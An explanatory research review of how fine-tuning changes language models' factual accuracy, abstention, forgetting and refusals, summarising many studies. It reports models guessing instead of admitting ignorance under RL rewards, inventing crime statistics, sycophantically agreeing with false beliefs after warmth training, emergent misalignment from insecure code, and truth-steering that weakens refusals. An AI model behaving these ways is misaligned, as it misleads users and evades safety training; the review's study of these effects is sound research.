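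Transfer looks better in other rows. After training on biographies, Mistral kept over half of its correct claims when explaining medical terms, dropped about three-quarters of the unsupported ones and declined no questions. On plots, it made ten claims per answer before and after training, but the number of correct ones rose from between one and two to nearly six. The plot result is the study's best evidence of transfer because shorter answers cannot explain it.

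Elsewhere, shorter answers probably account for part of the gain. The researchers tested this within each subject by training on answers filtered at random to keep as many claims as the internal filter did. This raised Mistral's precision on biographies from 30% to 53%, about half the improvement from the internal filter. They did not repeat this control across subjects.

Some of the remaining claims also contain very little information. Two annotators read 100 biographies by the Mistral model trained on biographies. They gave the lowest mark for detail to answers such as "Gregor Wentzel was born and is known for his work." Both gave the highest mark to only 37%.

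### Why familiar facts matter

Training on Wikipedia's own text worked less well than training on the models' filtered answers, and lowered Llama-2's precision on plots from 47% to 26%. Training on search-based biographies had a similar effect in the FLAME experiments.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause using short factual questions and Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the model each question many times, with varied prompts, and labelled the fact "unknown" if it never answered correctly. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions covered other facts, so learning the unknown facts could not help the model answer them.

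The model learned unknown facts slowly. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, the model had learned few of these facts, and they did almost no harm. They did a great deal of harm if training continued until the model had memorised everything. After training only on unknown facts, the model still correctly answered 96% of the questions it had known best if training stopped early, but only 56% if training ran to the end.

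The damage spread to kinds of question that the training data did not contain. For seven held-out kinds, Gekhman and colleagues fitted this relationship:

accuracy (%) = 36.2 + 3.2 × K − 3.0 × U

The predicted score depends on how much of the training set consists of known facts the model has learned to answer, and how much consists of unknown facts it has learned to answer. On kinds of question not used in training, a model that has memorised a training set of known facts should score about 39%, and one that has memorised unknown facts about 33%. On the kinds used in training, the figures are 44% and 29%. The gap on new kinds of question is roughly 40% as large, so training on unfamiliar answers about where places are could cause mistakes about who founded a company.

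According to the literature review in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Kang and colleagues (2024) suggested that when a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, it imitates the responses paired with unfamiliar examples in its training data. If those responses were confident statements of fact, the model makes a confident guess.

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on longer answers, using a small base model, Qwen3-4B, and a general set of assistant conversations. A claim counted as known if the base model could recall it in response to several differently worded questions. The three versions of the training set each had 1,777 answers and 302 examples of declining to answer, and differed only in which factual claims stayed in the answers. The table shows the results for 500 biographies.

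| Known share of factual claims in training | Precision | Supported claims in total | Biographies declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

Training on familiar facts improved precision, but a half-familiar training set gave no better precision than a wholly unfamiliar one. The last column is more surprising, because all three models were trained on the same number of examples of declining to answer. Those examples apparently work only if the other training answers do not state facts unfamiliar to the model.

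The most precise model also made the fewest correct claims in total. Here, too, much of the gain in reliability came from saying less. Becker and colleagues point out that their version of FActScore counts a declined request as fully supported. This model therefore scored 70%, although its precision on the biographies it wrote was 52%.

In a test with false-premise questions, a model trained on claims it was already familiar with declined 64% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 57% after ordinary fine-tuning. But it also declined more questions that had good answers, and its overall accuracy was lower, at 71% compared with 73%.

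### Errors that abstention training misses

If training on unfamiliar facts encourages guessing, a developer can keep the questions about those facts and replace the answers with "I don't know". When Gekhman and colleagues did this, accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43% to 62%. But the model answered only 59% of the questions, so the share of all questions it answered correctly fell to about 36%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

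Some errors hardly respond to this training. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) divided wrong answers by cause. A model with no information about Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" because it is a plausible city. Given the same sentence about Barack Obama, it may answer "Chicago" because the two names often appear together in its training text, an association that is real but misleading here.

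To sort thousands of errors in this way, the researchers stopped information about the subject's name from reaching the rest of the network and measured how far the predicted answer changed. A large change meant that the model had relied on something it had learned about the subject. They then trained Llama-3-8B to decline 1,000 questions where it had guessed without such an association, along with 1,000 questions whose correct answers it was to keep. On new questions, the trained model declined:

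- 82% of those it had previously got wrong without an association
- 28% of those it had got wrong because of an association
- 29.5% of those it had answered correctly

The model was therefore no more likely to decline a question when an association had misled it than when it had the right answer. Training directly on the association errors barely helped, as the model then declined only 33% of new questions of this kind. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the network's internal activity, which looks much the same whether the model recalls a true fact or a misleading association.

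The tests used only short sentence completions, so the percentages may differ for full biographies. But the finding matters for any developer who tests abstention on obscure names, because association errors made up only 1% of answers about little-known subjects, compared with 14% for the best-known ones. It also suggests a weakness in the internal filter described above, which relies on a similar probe. In Cheang and colleagues' tests, such probes distinguished correct answers well from uninformed guesses but poorly from association errors. The filter might well pass the false claim that Obama was born in Chicago.

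### Truthfulness as a persona

A model may repeat a falsehood because of a misleading association or because many people have written it down. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) studied the second kind of error in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* and found much broader transfer.

Pretraining text comes from many sources, some more reliable than others. Reliable sources tend to resemble each other, for example in their formal style and the facts they agree on. A model that learns to predict all this text may therefore learn to represent reliable sources as a type, which the researchers call a truthful persona. Fine-tuning on a few true answers could then make the model write like such a source on every topic, without teaching it any new facts.

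To test this, they fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on 80% of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether blood type affects personality. On the remaining questions, which concerned unrelated facts, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% when a judge model graded them, and from 32% to 58% when the researchers did. Training on a fifth of the data had the same effect. Truthfulness also improved when they held out whole categories, such as health and law together with other specialist subjects.

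Experiments with small models trained from scratch on arithmetic support the explanation. The equations came from simulated sources that varied in reliability. The models applied what they had learned about a source's reliability to an operation they had not seen it use, but only if the reliable sources in the data formed a recognisable group.

The persona account explains less about biographies. Joshi and colleagues excluded details that a model makes up, and imitating a reliable source does not give a model a date of birth it lacks. They also warn that many TruthfulQA questions contain false premises and that "no" is often the right answer, so the model may have learned a shortcut. On a separate set of misconceptions, the figure rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers had a clearer effect, cutting it to 31%.

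In one of their controls, fine-tuning on correct answers to ordinary trivia questions reduced truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 39% to 24%, according to the judge model. Training on the trivia pairs in *Beyond Under-Alignment* similarly worsened performance on questions with false premises. In both cases, training on correct answers seems to have made the models worse at noticing problems with a question.

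### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from the kinds of question tested. Both studies requested long answers on subjects outside the training data and mostly found improvement. The losses in *Beyond Under-Alignment* were on false premises and short questions, which the cross-subject tests in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* did not include. *The Curious Case* therefore gives evidence of transfer to new topics, but *Beyond Under-Alignment* shows that training can fail to transfer to new kinds of task.

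The gains on long answers still differ in size, with at most four points in one study and often twenty or more in the other. Both studies tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose biographies started at 82% precision in the first and 32% in the second. The first asked about celebrities and the second about thousands of people with Wikipedia pages, many of them obscure. The checkers differed too, but leaving out claims can raise precision far more when most of them are wrong.

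The models in the two studies also learned different habits from their training data. The second study trained on short answers and apologies for not knowing, and its models learned to write less and sometimes to decline. The first trained on pairs of full biographies. After DPO, Llama-2 included slightly more correct claims than before (29, up from 27), so its precision could improve only if the claims themselves got better.

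Finally, the same result can be a gain or a loss depending on the metric. In a separate experiment, *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* trained models on their own answers to trivia questions. With the external filter, Llama-2's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 60% to 66%, but it declined to answer 54% of all questions. The share of all questions it answered correctly therefore fell by half, to about 30%. *Beyond Under-Alignment* reports accuracy on its short questions but no separate abstention rate, so it is unclear how many of the losses were wrong answers rather than abstentions.

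Recent work has the same ambiguity. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on short true and false statements in Hindi and then had it write biographies in Hindi. Their two methods both used the model's more reliable judgments of the same statements in English as a guide. Precision rose from 27% to 32% with the first method and to 33% with the second, so training on single statements carried over to longer text. But the average number of correct claims per biography fell from 3.2 to 2.7 with the first method and rose to 3.6 with the second.

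## Why training on a few inputs changes answers to unrelated ones

Fine-tuning a model on biographies adjusts weights that it also uses to write poems, computer code and medical advice. How much those other answers change, and in which direction, depends on how the model uses the shared weights for each kind of input.

### One training step and two inputs

The loss L(x) measures how badly the model does on an input x. In supervised fine-tuning, it is high when the model gives the example answer a low probability. The gradient of the loss, ∇L(x), is a list with one number per weight, showing how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased. A training step moves the weights in the opposite direction:

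new weights = old weights − η ∇L(x)

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. To estimate the effect on another input z, multiply each weight's change by the matching number in z's own gradient and add up the results. This sum is a dot product, so the estimate is:

change in L(z) ≈ −η ∇L(z)·∇L(x)

The step on x also improves the model's performance on z if the gradients for x and z point in broadly the same direction, and worsens it if they point in opposite directions. The topics of x and z affect this result only by affecting the gradients.

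Consider as an example a model with two weights, both starting at 1. It multiplies each of an input's two numbers by the corresponding weight and adds the results. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is the error times the input.

| | Training input x = (1, 2) | Other input z = (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 4 | 2 |
| Answer before the step | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient of the loss | (−1, −2) | (2, 1) |
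| Answer after a step with η = 0.01 | 3.05 | 3.04 |
| Loss before | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Loss after | 0.451 | 0.541 |

The answer to x was too low, so the step raised the weights to 1.01 and 1.02. That also raised the answer to z, which was already too high. The dot product is −4, so the formula predicts that the loss on z will rise by 0.04. The actual rise is 0.041. If the correct answer to z had been 4, the same step would have lowered the loss on z.

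The approximation fails when steps are large. With η = 0.5, the formula predicts that the loss on x will fall by 2.5, which is impossible because the loss started at 0.5 and can't go below zero. The step overshoots, and the loss rises to 1.125. The formula also misses gradual damage to answers that are already exactly right. If the correct answer to z had been 3, its gradient and the predicted harm would both have been zero, but the answer would still have moved to 3.04. A change that small hardly matters, but it might after thousands of steps in the same direction.

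Gradients also change during training, so a calculation made at the start can become inaccurate. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that applies this kind of analysis to language models, reports that the similarity between two inputs' gradients stays fairly stable during training. This makes the formula more useful than the changing gradients would suggest.

Tests on real language models give this explanation modest support. Training on insecure code can cause emergent misalignment, and *Follow the Gradient* (2026) tested whether the code's gradients resembled those of the later misbehaviour. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the similarity scored 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model.

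*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) examined the first training step. Insecure code pushed the model towards broad misbehaviour more strongly than the same code presented as teaching material. The overlap between the insecure-code update and the direction of broad misbehaviour was small, with a cosine of 0.019 on a scale from −1 to 1. Two random directions among a million weights would typically have a cosine of about 0.001, so the overlap is probably not due to chance. But it isn't specific to harmful data, since harmless chat data scored 0.023.

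### A lower limit on spillover

Training the two-weight model until it answers x correctly moves the weights to 1.2 and 1.4 and raises the answer to z from 3 to 3.8. Weights of 2/3 and 5/3 would also give the right answer to x, and would keep the answer to z at 3. Gradient descent (repeated steps of the kind above) doesn't reach them because every step on x changes the two weights in the ratio 1 to 2. They are also further from the starting weights than the ones training finds, at a distance of 0.75 against 0.45. Keeping the weights close to where they started therefore doesn't guarantee that other answers stay the same.

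Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove a general version of this. They assume that the developer uses gradient descent on a squared-error loss, that there are far fewer training examples than weights, and that the weights move so little that the model's answers change almost in proportion to them. Spillover is half the average squared change in the model's answers to some other set of inputs. Leaving out a scaling factor, their result is:

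spillover ≥ c × (γ × r ÷ σ)²

Here r is the size of the errors on the training examples before fine-tuning, and c is a constant. σ is the most that the answers to those examples can change per unit of movement in the weights. The overlap, γ, is the least that answers to the other inputs typically change per unit of movement, over all the directions in which training on the examples can move the weights.

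The proof starts from the fact that correcting errors of size r requires moving the weights a distance of at least roughly r ÷ σ. Gradient descent keeps almost all of that movement in directions set by the training examples, and any movement in those directions changes the other answers by at least γ per unit of distance. For the two-weight model, r is 1, σ is 2.24 and γ is 1.79, so the change should be about 0.8, which matches the actual change.

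Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory on small artificial models, the most complex of which had a single attention layer, the main component of modern language models. They trained each model on two kinds of input, A and B, then changed the correct answers for 32 examples of A. In the attention model, the average spillover onto B was 0.006 when A and B shared no main directions and 0.149 when they shared all of them. A penalty on changing the weights made them change much less, but spillover was still large when the overlap was large.

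The researchers also found that spillover could grow as B moved further from A, and concluded that distance between inputs cannot explain the spillover. This experiment is less convincing, because they increased the distance by spreading B's inputs out more, and in a linear model larger inputs produce larger changes in the answers anyway.

The theorem does not cover the loss normally used to train language models, and Awasthi and colleagues ran no experiments on language models. Its guarantee also weakens as the number of training examples grows, because γ depends on the direction that affects other answers least, and more examples add more directions. Spillover includes every change, whether welcome transfer or a harmful side effect.

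### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of existing abilities when a model trains on something new. Researchers have studied it in neural networks since the 1980s. Each step on the new task can slightly weaken an old ability, and if the training data contains no examples of that ability, no later step repairs the damage. InstructGPT's decline in reading comprehension and translation is one example.

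Forgetting can also look like a new behaviour. A model that forgets part of its safety training may give harmful answers without having learned anything harmful. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) suggests that emergent misalignment may be entangled with forgetting.

The training method seems to affect how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a small Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. Benchmark scores hardly changed as models improved at the new task through reinforcement learning, but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply after maths training.

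Their explanation is that reinforcement learning is "on-policy", meaning the model trains on answers it has just written. They demonstrated this with small networks that had to label a picture of an even digit with any even number. If a network already answers "4", reinforcement learning can leave that answer in place because the answer earns full reward. In supervised training, the label might be "8", which is equally correct but requires a bigger change.

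The researchers measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities to every answer and grows as those probabilities differ more. KL divergence from the starting model on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting among the small networks and 71% among the language models. The size of the weight change explained only 34% to 58% in the small networks, depending on the measure, which fits Awasthi and colleagues' view that it is a poor guide on its own. When the researchers chose correct labels that stayed as close as possible to the network's existing answers, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

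*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. In most cases the advantage remained without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Models forgot much less during supervised training if they wrote fresh training answers at the start of each pass through the data, but answers written only once, before training, were not enough. Factuality pairs for DPO usually come from the model before training, so they may also offer limited protection against forgetting, although the experiment did not test DPO.

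Fine-tuning on another model's answers may do less damage if the two models are similar. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-32B wrote the demonstrations. A Gemma model trained on them forgot much more than a smaller Qwen3 model did. This fits the factuality experiments, where familiar training material also worked better.

### Disputes about the cause of forgetting

Later work has challenged the role of KL divergence. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that on one of its two datasets, models with a larger divergence often lost less of their ability to follow instructions, though each correlation was based on only six models. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the model trained with reinforcement learning retained more of its earlier ability than the supervised one, despite having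 a larger KL divergence.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that divergence on the new task may be a poor measure of forgetting, because forgetting depends on how the model's answers change on the old tasks, and divergence on the new task reflects this only if the tasks are similar. They trained models that handle both images and text on a series of recent tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts, and found that reinforcement learning also caused catastrophic forgetting. They argue that earlier studies used datasets the models had probably seen in pretraining, which would make the abilities easier to keep.

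Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that much of the forgetting blamed on supervised training comes from poorly chosen settings. On a tool-use task, a lower learning rate and smaller batches (fewer examples per step) reduced new-task accuracy by about one percentage point but preserved nine points on older abilities. In an experiment from *Retaining by Doing*, similar changes let supervised training match reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

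Their main comparison was with self-distillation, an on-policy method in which a copy of the model, given the example answer, guides the model as it writes its own answer. They chose each method's settings using the sum of its scores on new and old tasks. The table shows changes in percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B.

| New task | Supervised: gain on new task | Supervised: loss on old tasks | Self-distillation: gain on new task | Self-distillation: loss on old tasks |
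|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Supervised training was competitive on the first two tasks and clearly worse on the bar exam. Choosing its chemistry settings only for accuracy on the new task would have gained another 2.2 points on chemistry but lost another 7.1 on the old tasks.

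This doesn't fully settle the matter, because Shenfeld and colleagues had also varied their settings and compared the best trade-offs, and Chen, Razin and colleagues had found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but held back learning. On-policy training still looks safer across a wide range of settings, but a careful developer can often get similar results without it. To do so, the developer has to test old abilities while choosing the settings. The choice of test matters because most of the losses that Joshi, Srebro and Malach found were on tasks where the model had to write something, such as code, maths solutions or replies to harmful requests. Multiple-choice scores, including those on TruthfulQA, changed much less.

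### What is different about narrow data

If every training example is an encyclopedia-style biography, a model that writes like an encyclopedia only when asked for biographies gets the same loss as one that writes that way all the time. *Narrow finetuning is different* (2025), an informal note by Stewy Slocum and a co-author who posts as "cloud", calls this underspecification. The broader behaviour can be easier to learn, as *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found with harmful data.

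The note describes two further problems, salience and fragility. Concepts from the training data can become too prominent inside the model, and the new behaviour may break down when the context changes. Slocum encountered salience when training models on documents about invented facts. The models sometimes mentioned these facts in conversations only slightly related to them, and traces of the facts were present in the models' internal activity before anyone asked a relevant question.

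In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models of 1 to 32 billion parameters with their starting models. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through each pair and recorded the activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers, for the first five tokens of each sample. They averaged the difference between the two models' activations and translated it into the words it most resembled. Depending on the kind of model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words related to the fine-tuning topic, although the web text had nothing to do with it.

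They also added an enlarged version of the difference to the activations while the model generated text. With this addition, a model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

The researchers tested how much the traces reveal by asking GPT-5 to work out what each model had been trained on. With the traces and up to five questions to the models, it identified the broad topic or aim for 91% of them. Without the traces, it did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Someone who only talks to a model can therefore miss a change that is easy to find inside it.

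The traces appear to be a form of overfitting, learning features of the training data that do not hold elsewhere. All the documents in a narrow dataset share a theme, so a model can lower its loss by representing that theme constantly. When the researchers restored the starting model's activity along the trace in three fine-tuned models, all three became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary web text. The result for the third, a small Gemma model, was unclear because its activity had changed so much overall.

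Researchers often use narrowly trained models to study problems that might arise in ordinary post-training, the broad training that turns a base model into an assistant. Minder and colleagues warn that these models may be poor stand-ins, because broad chat training left few or no readable traces, and training on a wider subject area left weaker traces than narrow training did. GPT-5 still identified the narrow topic about as well when the researchers compared the narrowly trained models with the original base models, even though that difference included all the chat training. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, but the model sometimes learned the intended facts less well.

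Narrowness seems to be a matter of degree, including in factuality training. A commenter on the LessWrong note made this point in reply to another, who had objected that all training after pretraining is narrow. Some of the models Minder and colleagues studied were trained on 40,000 documents about one invented topic. Biographies of thousands of different people are more varied, so training on them may leave weaker traces, but they still share a format and a tone.

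### Links left by earlier training

The effect of fine-tuning also depends on what the starting model has learned. Behaviours may be connected because they share internal features, as refusal and truthfulness appear to, or because earlier training text described them together. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately created connections of the second kind.

Researchers wrote 1,000 documents about a fictional character with two unrelated traits and mixed them with ordinary web text. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. After this training, the models showed neither trait in conversation. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 1,000 questions and answers that displayed only the rubber-duck style, and the models began urging users to let their friendships fade.

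Across three characters and two models, the untrained trait appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to questions designed to bring it out. It never appeared in models trained only on the documents or only on the later fine-tuning data. Two starting models can therefore give the same answers on a test but respond very differently to the same fine-tuning data.

The link was fairly specific. When the researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on a similar trait that the documents had not described, such as a love of eagles when the character loved owls, the linked trait appeared in at most 10% of answers. But links could form chains. Another set of documents described a different character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style then led to whisky recommendations in 64% of answers, although no document mentioned both.

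The experiment shows that such links can form, but it is weak evidence of how common they are. Each trait had only ten test questions, and the documents stated the connections unusually plainly. For example, the instructions for writing the documents about the owl-loving character specified that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers a different tree. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether the more varied text of ordinary pretraining has similar effects.

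A developer can look for some of these links before fine-tuning by prompting the model. When the researchers instructed the document-trained Qwen model to show one trait, the other appeared in 45% to 56% of answers. The same instructions had no such effect on a model that had not been trained on the documents.

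## Side effects on refusals, admissions of ignorance and accuracy

A model refuses when it declines a request that looks harmful, and abstains when it declines because it lacks the knowledge to answer. Training aimed at some other behaviour can make refusals or abstentions too rare or too common, and can make the answers the model does give less accurate.

### Truthfulness and refusal

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found that making a model more truthful can weaken its refusals of harmful requests. Most of their evidence comes from steering, which changes a model's activations as it generates text, without changing its weights. They first trained a very small LoRA correction on TruthfulQA questions paired with wrong answers. Adding the correction's effect to the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct made the model less truthful, and subtracting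 enough of it made the model more truthful.

The table shows the results for increasing amounts of subtraction. AdvBench and StrongReject are sets of harmful requests, and the last two columns give the share of requests in each set that received an unsafe answer.

| Steering strength towards truth | TruthfulQA score | AdvBench | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 14.4 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
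| 1 | 13.8 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6 | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2 | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0 | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1 | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Up to strength 2, steering increased compliance with harmful requests only slightly, but it also raised the TruthfulQA score by only 1.2 points. At strength 3, the score rose by 5.8 points, and the model complied with more than a quarter of the AdvBench requests. Results at the highest strengths are hard to interpret because very strong steering can disturb a model in ways that have little to do with truth or refusal. However, two established steering methods, ITI and TruthX, also raised both truthfulness and harmful compliance.

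A model can score higher on TruthfulQA and still get facts wrong. In the paper's example of a more truthful answer, a model gives crime rates for six racial and ethnic groups, where the ordinary model declined to answer. All six rates end in 44.6 or 44.9, so the model probably made them up.

To find out why truthfulness and refusal might be connected, the researchers looked at attention heads, the components that move information between the words of a text. They disabled one head at a time and measured how far the log-probabilities of a right and a wrong answer fell:

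influence = fall for the wrong answer − fall for the right answer

If disabling a head lowers the wrong answer's log-probability by 0.5 and the right answer's by 0.1, the head's influence is 0.4, meaning it was promoting the wrong answer. The researchers then used the same method on harmful requests, comparing refusals with compliant answers. Many of the heads that supported refusals also supported wrong answers, and steering the model towards truth made the refusal heads less active.

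Suppressing 20 of the shared heads made the model comply with many more harmful requests. This confirms that those heads matter for refusal, though the researchers had selected them partly because they seemed to. It doesn't show that every way of reducing falsehoods must weaken refusals.

Their proposed remedy protects the part of the shared heads' output that carries refusal. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, identifies the features linked to refusal but not to wrong answers. At each training step, the method then removes the part of the update that would alter those features. Mahmoud and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning the same Llama model on commonsense questions:

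| Training | AdvBench requests answered | Average accuracy on seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 67.2% |
| All weights | 9.2% | 68.7% |
| LoRA | 2.9% | 76.4% |
| With the remedy | 0.6% | 75.1% |

The paper's scores for the seven tasks average 68.7% after training all weights, so the remedy improves accuracy by about six points. The paper instead reports that average as 56.2% and the gain as about 19 points. The remedy still preserved refusals with little loss of accuracy compared with LoRA, but the test did not involve factuality training.

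The steering result may not carry over to training. Steering pushes every answer in one direction, whereas training on ranked biographies can change a model in many ways and need not suppress the same heads. Other steering results are milder. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of side effects from steering, reports that successful reductions in hallucination (stating false or unsupported things as fact) generally had minimal side effects. The exceptions included one model that became more biased and lost some of its refusals. A developer who trains for factuality should therefore test refusals before and after, but has no good reason yet to expect a loss as large as the one at strength 3.

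### Abstention after training on maths

Training for another skill can also damage honesty, sometimes because of a flaw in the reward. Reinforcement learning on maths problems typically gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a probability p of guessing correctly, a guess gets an average reward of p and "I don't know" gets 0, so guessing is never worse than abstaining, however small p is.

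Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how reinforcement fine-tuning affected four models' willingness to admit ignorance. They tested the models, which had up to 8 billion parameters, on unanswerable questions before and after training them on about 40,000 competition problems. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so for 30% of unanswerable maths problems before training and 8% after. The other models also abstained less after training.

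To correct this, the researchers replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these versions by deleting or changing key details. In one original problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting at 1, and the task is to find that number from the average of the rest. The unanswerable version omits the starting number, so many answers are possible. A model trained in the standard way assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37, while one trained on the mixture replied that it didn't know.

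The next table compares the two kinds of training. The first two pairs of columns show how often the model abstained on unanswerable questions, and the last pair shows accuracy on ordinary school maths.

| Model | Maths: standard | Maths: mixed | Factual: standard | Factual: mixed | School maths: standard | School maths: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% | 90% | 88% |
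| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% | 80% | 80% |

After learning to abstain on maths problems, the three larger models began to abstain on some factual questions too, such as where all aliens are located. The smallest model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data. Too many unanswerable problems made the larger models less accurate on answerable ones. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

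Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. The evidence for this is incomplete, because all five of their tests with answerable questions were on maths or closely related subjects. A model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would get a perfect score on the factual test. The new reward also still encourages guessing when a question has an answer that the model can't find, because a guess earns more on average than an abstention. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the training problems and found that about 13% of o3-mini's changes had not worked as intended.

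### Factual errors in reasoning models

Reasoning models have had a lot of this kind of training, and some make more factual errors than similar models without it. Chen and colleagues, whose three-part factuality reward appears earlier, also used their six sets of requests for long, factual answers to compare two pairs of existing models. The last column shows how often a GPT-4o judge preferred the reasoning model's answer.

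| Model | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55% |

Precision was 13 points lower for QwQ and 10 points lower for R1, and both did worse on all six sets. QwQ's answers contained more correct information as well as more errors, while R1's contained less correct information. The judge preferred the less accurate model in both pairs, so a developer who relied on general quality ratings could have missed the drop in accuracy.

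Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is reinforcement learning focused on maths and code. The comparison can't confirm this, because the models in each pair also differ in other parts of their training. For example, DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model, not from the released V3. Writing out a chain of reasoning is probably not the cause in itself, since Chen and colleagues' own reasoning model became much more precise when the reward included factuality. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer reasoning models may behave differently.

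### Warmth and accuracy

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tests whether a change of tone affects factual accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models on 3,667 chatbot replies that GPT-4o had rewritten in a warmer style. They instructed GPT-4o to preserve the meaning and accuracy of each reply, so the training data was not supposed to teach any new errors.

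The warm models nevertheless made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on questions about conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise, adjusted for differences between models and tasks, was 7.4 points, which is the best figure to use for plain questions. The rises of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's summary are larger than any of the four averages.

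The gap between the warm and original models also depended on what else the user wrote. It was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and 5.2 points when the user expressed deference to the model. In one example, a user says they feel low and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

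Several checks suggest that warmth itself was responsible. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect to 7.0 points. Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Instructing a model to be warm, without fine-tuning it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

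The researchers suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, where people soften bad news or avoid contradicting a friend. A model trained on that text may have learned to associate a warm tone with agreement. If so, the link formed naturally between these traits is like those Hahm and colleagues created on purpose. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

Common benchmarks barely revealed the problem. Scores for general knowledge and school maths hardly changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused AdvBench requests about as often as the originals. The training data may have helped preserve refusals, because the researchers deliberately included them as one of six equally common types of reply. Many companies would leave refusals out when training a model to be friendly, so their models might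 refuse harmful requests less often after training.

### Refusals after harmless training

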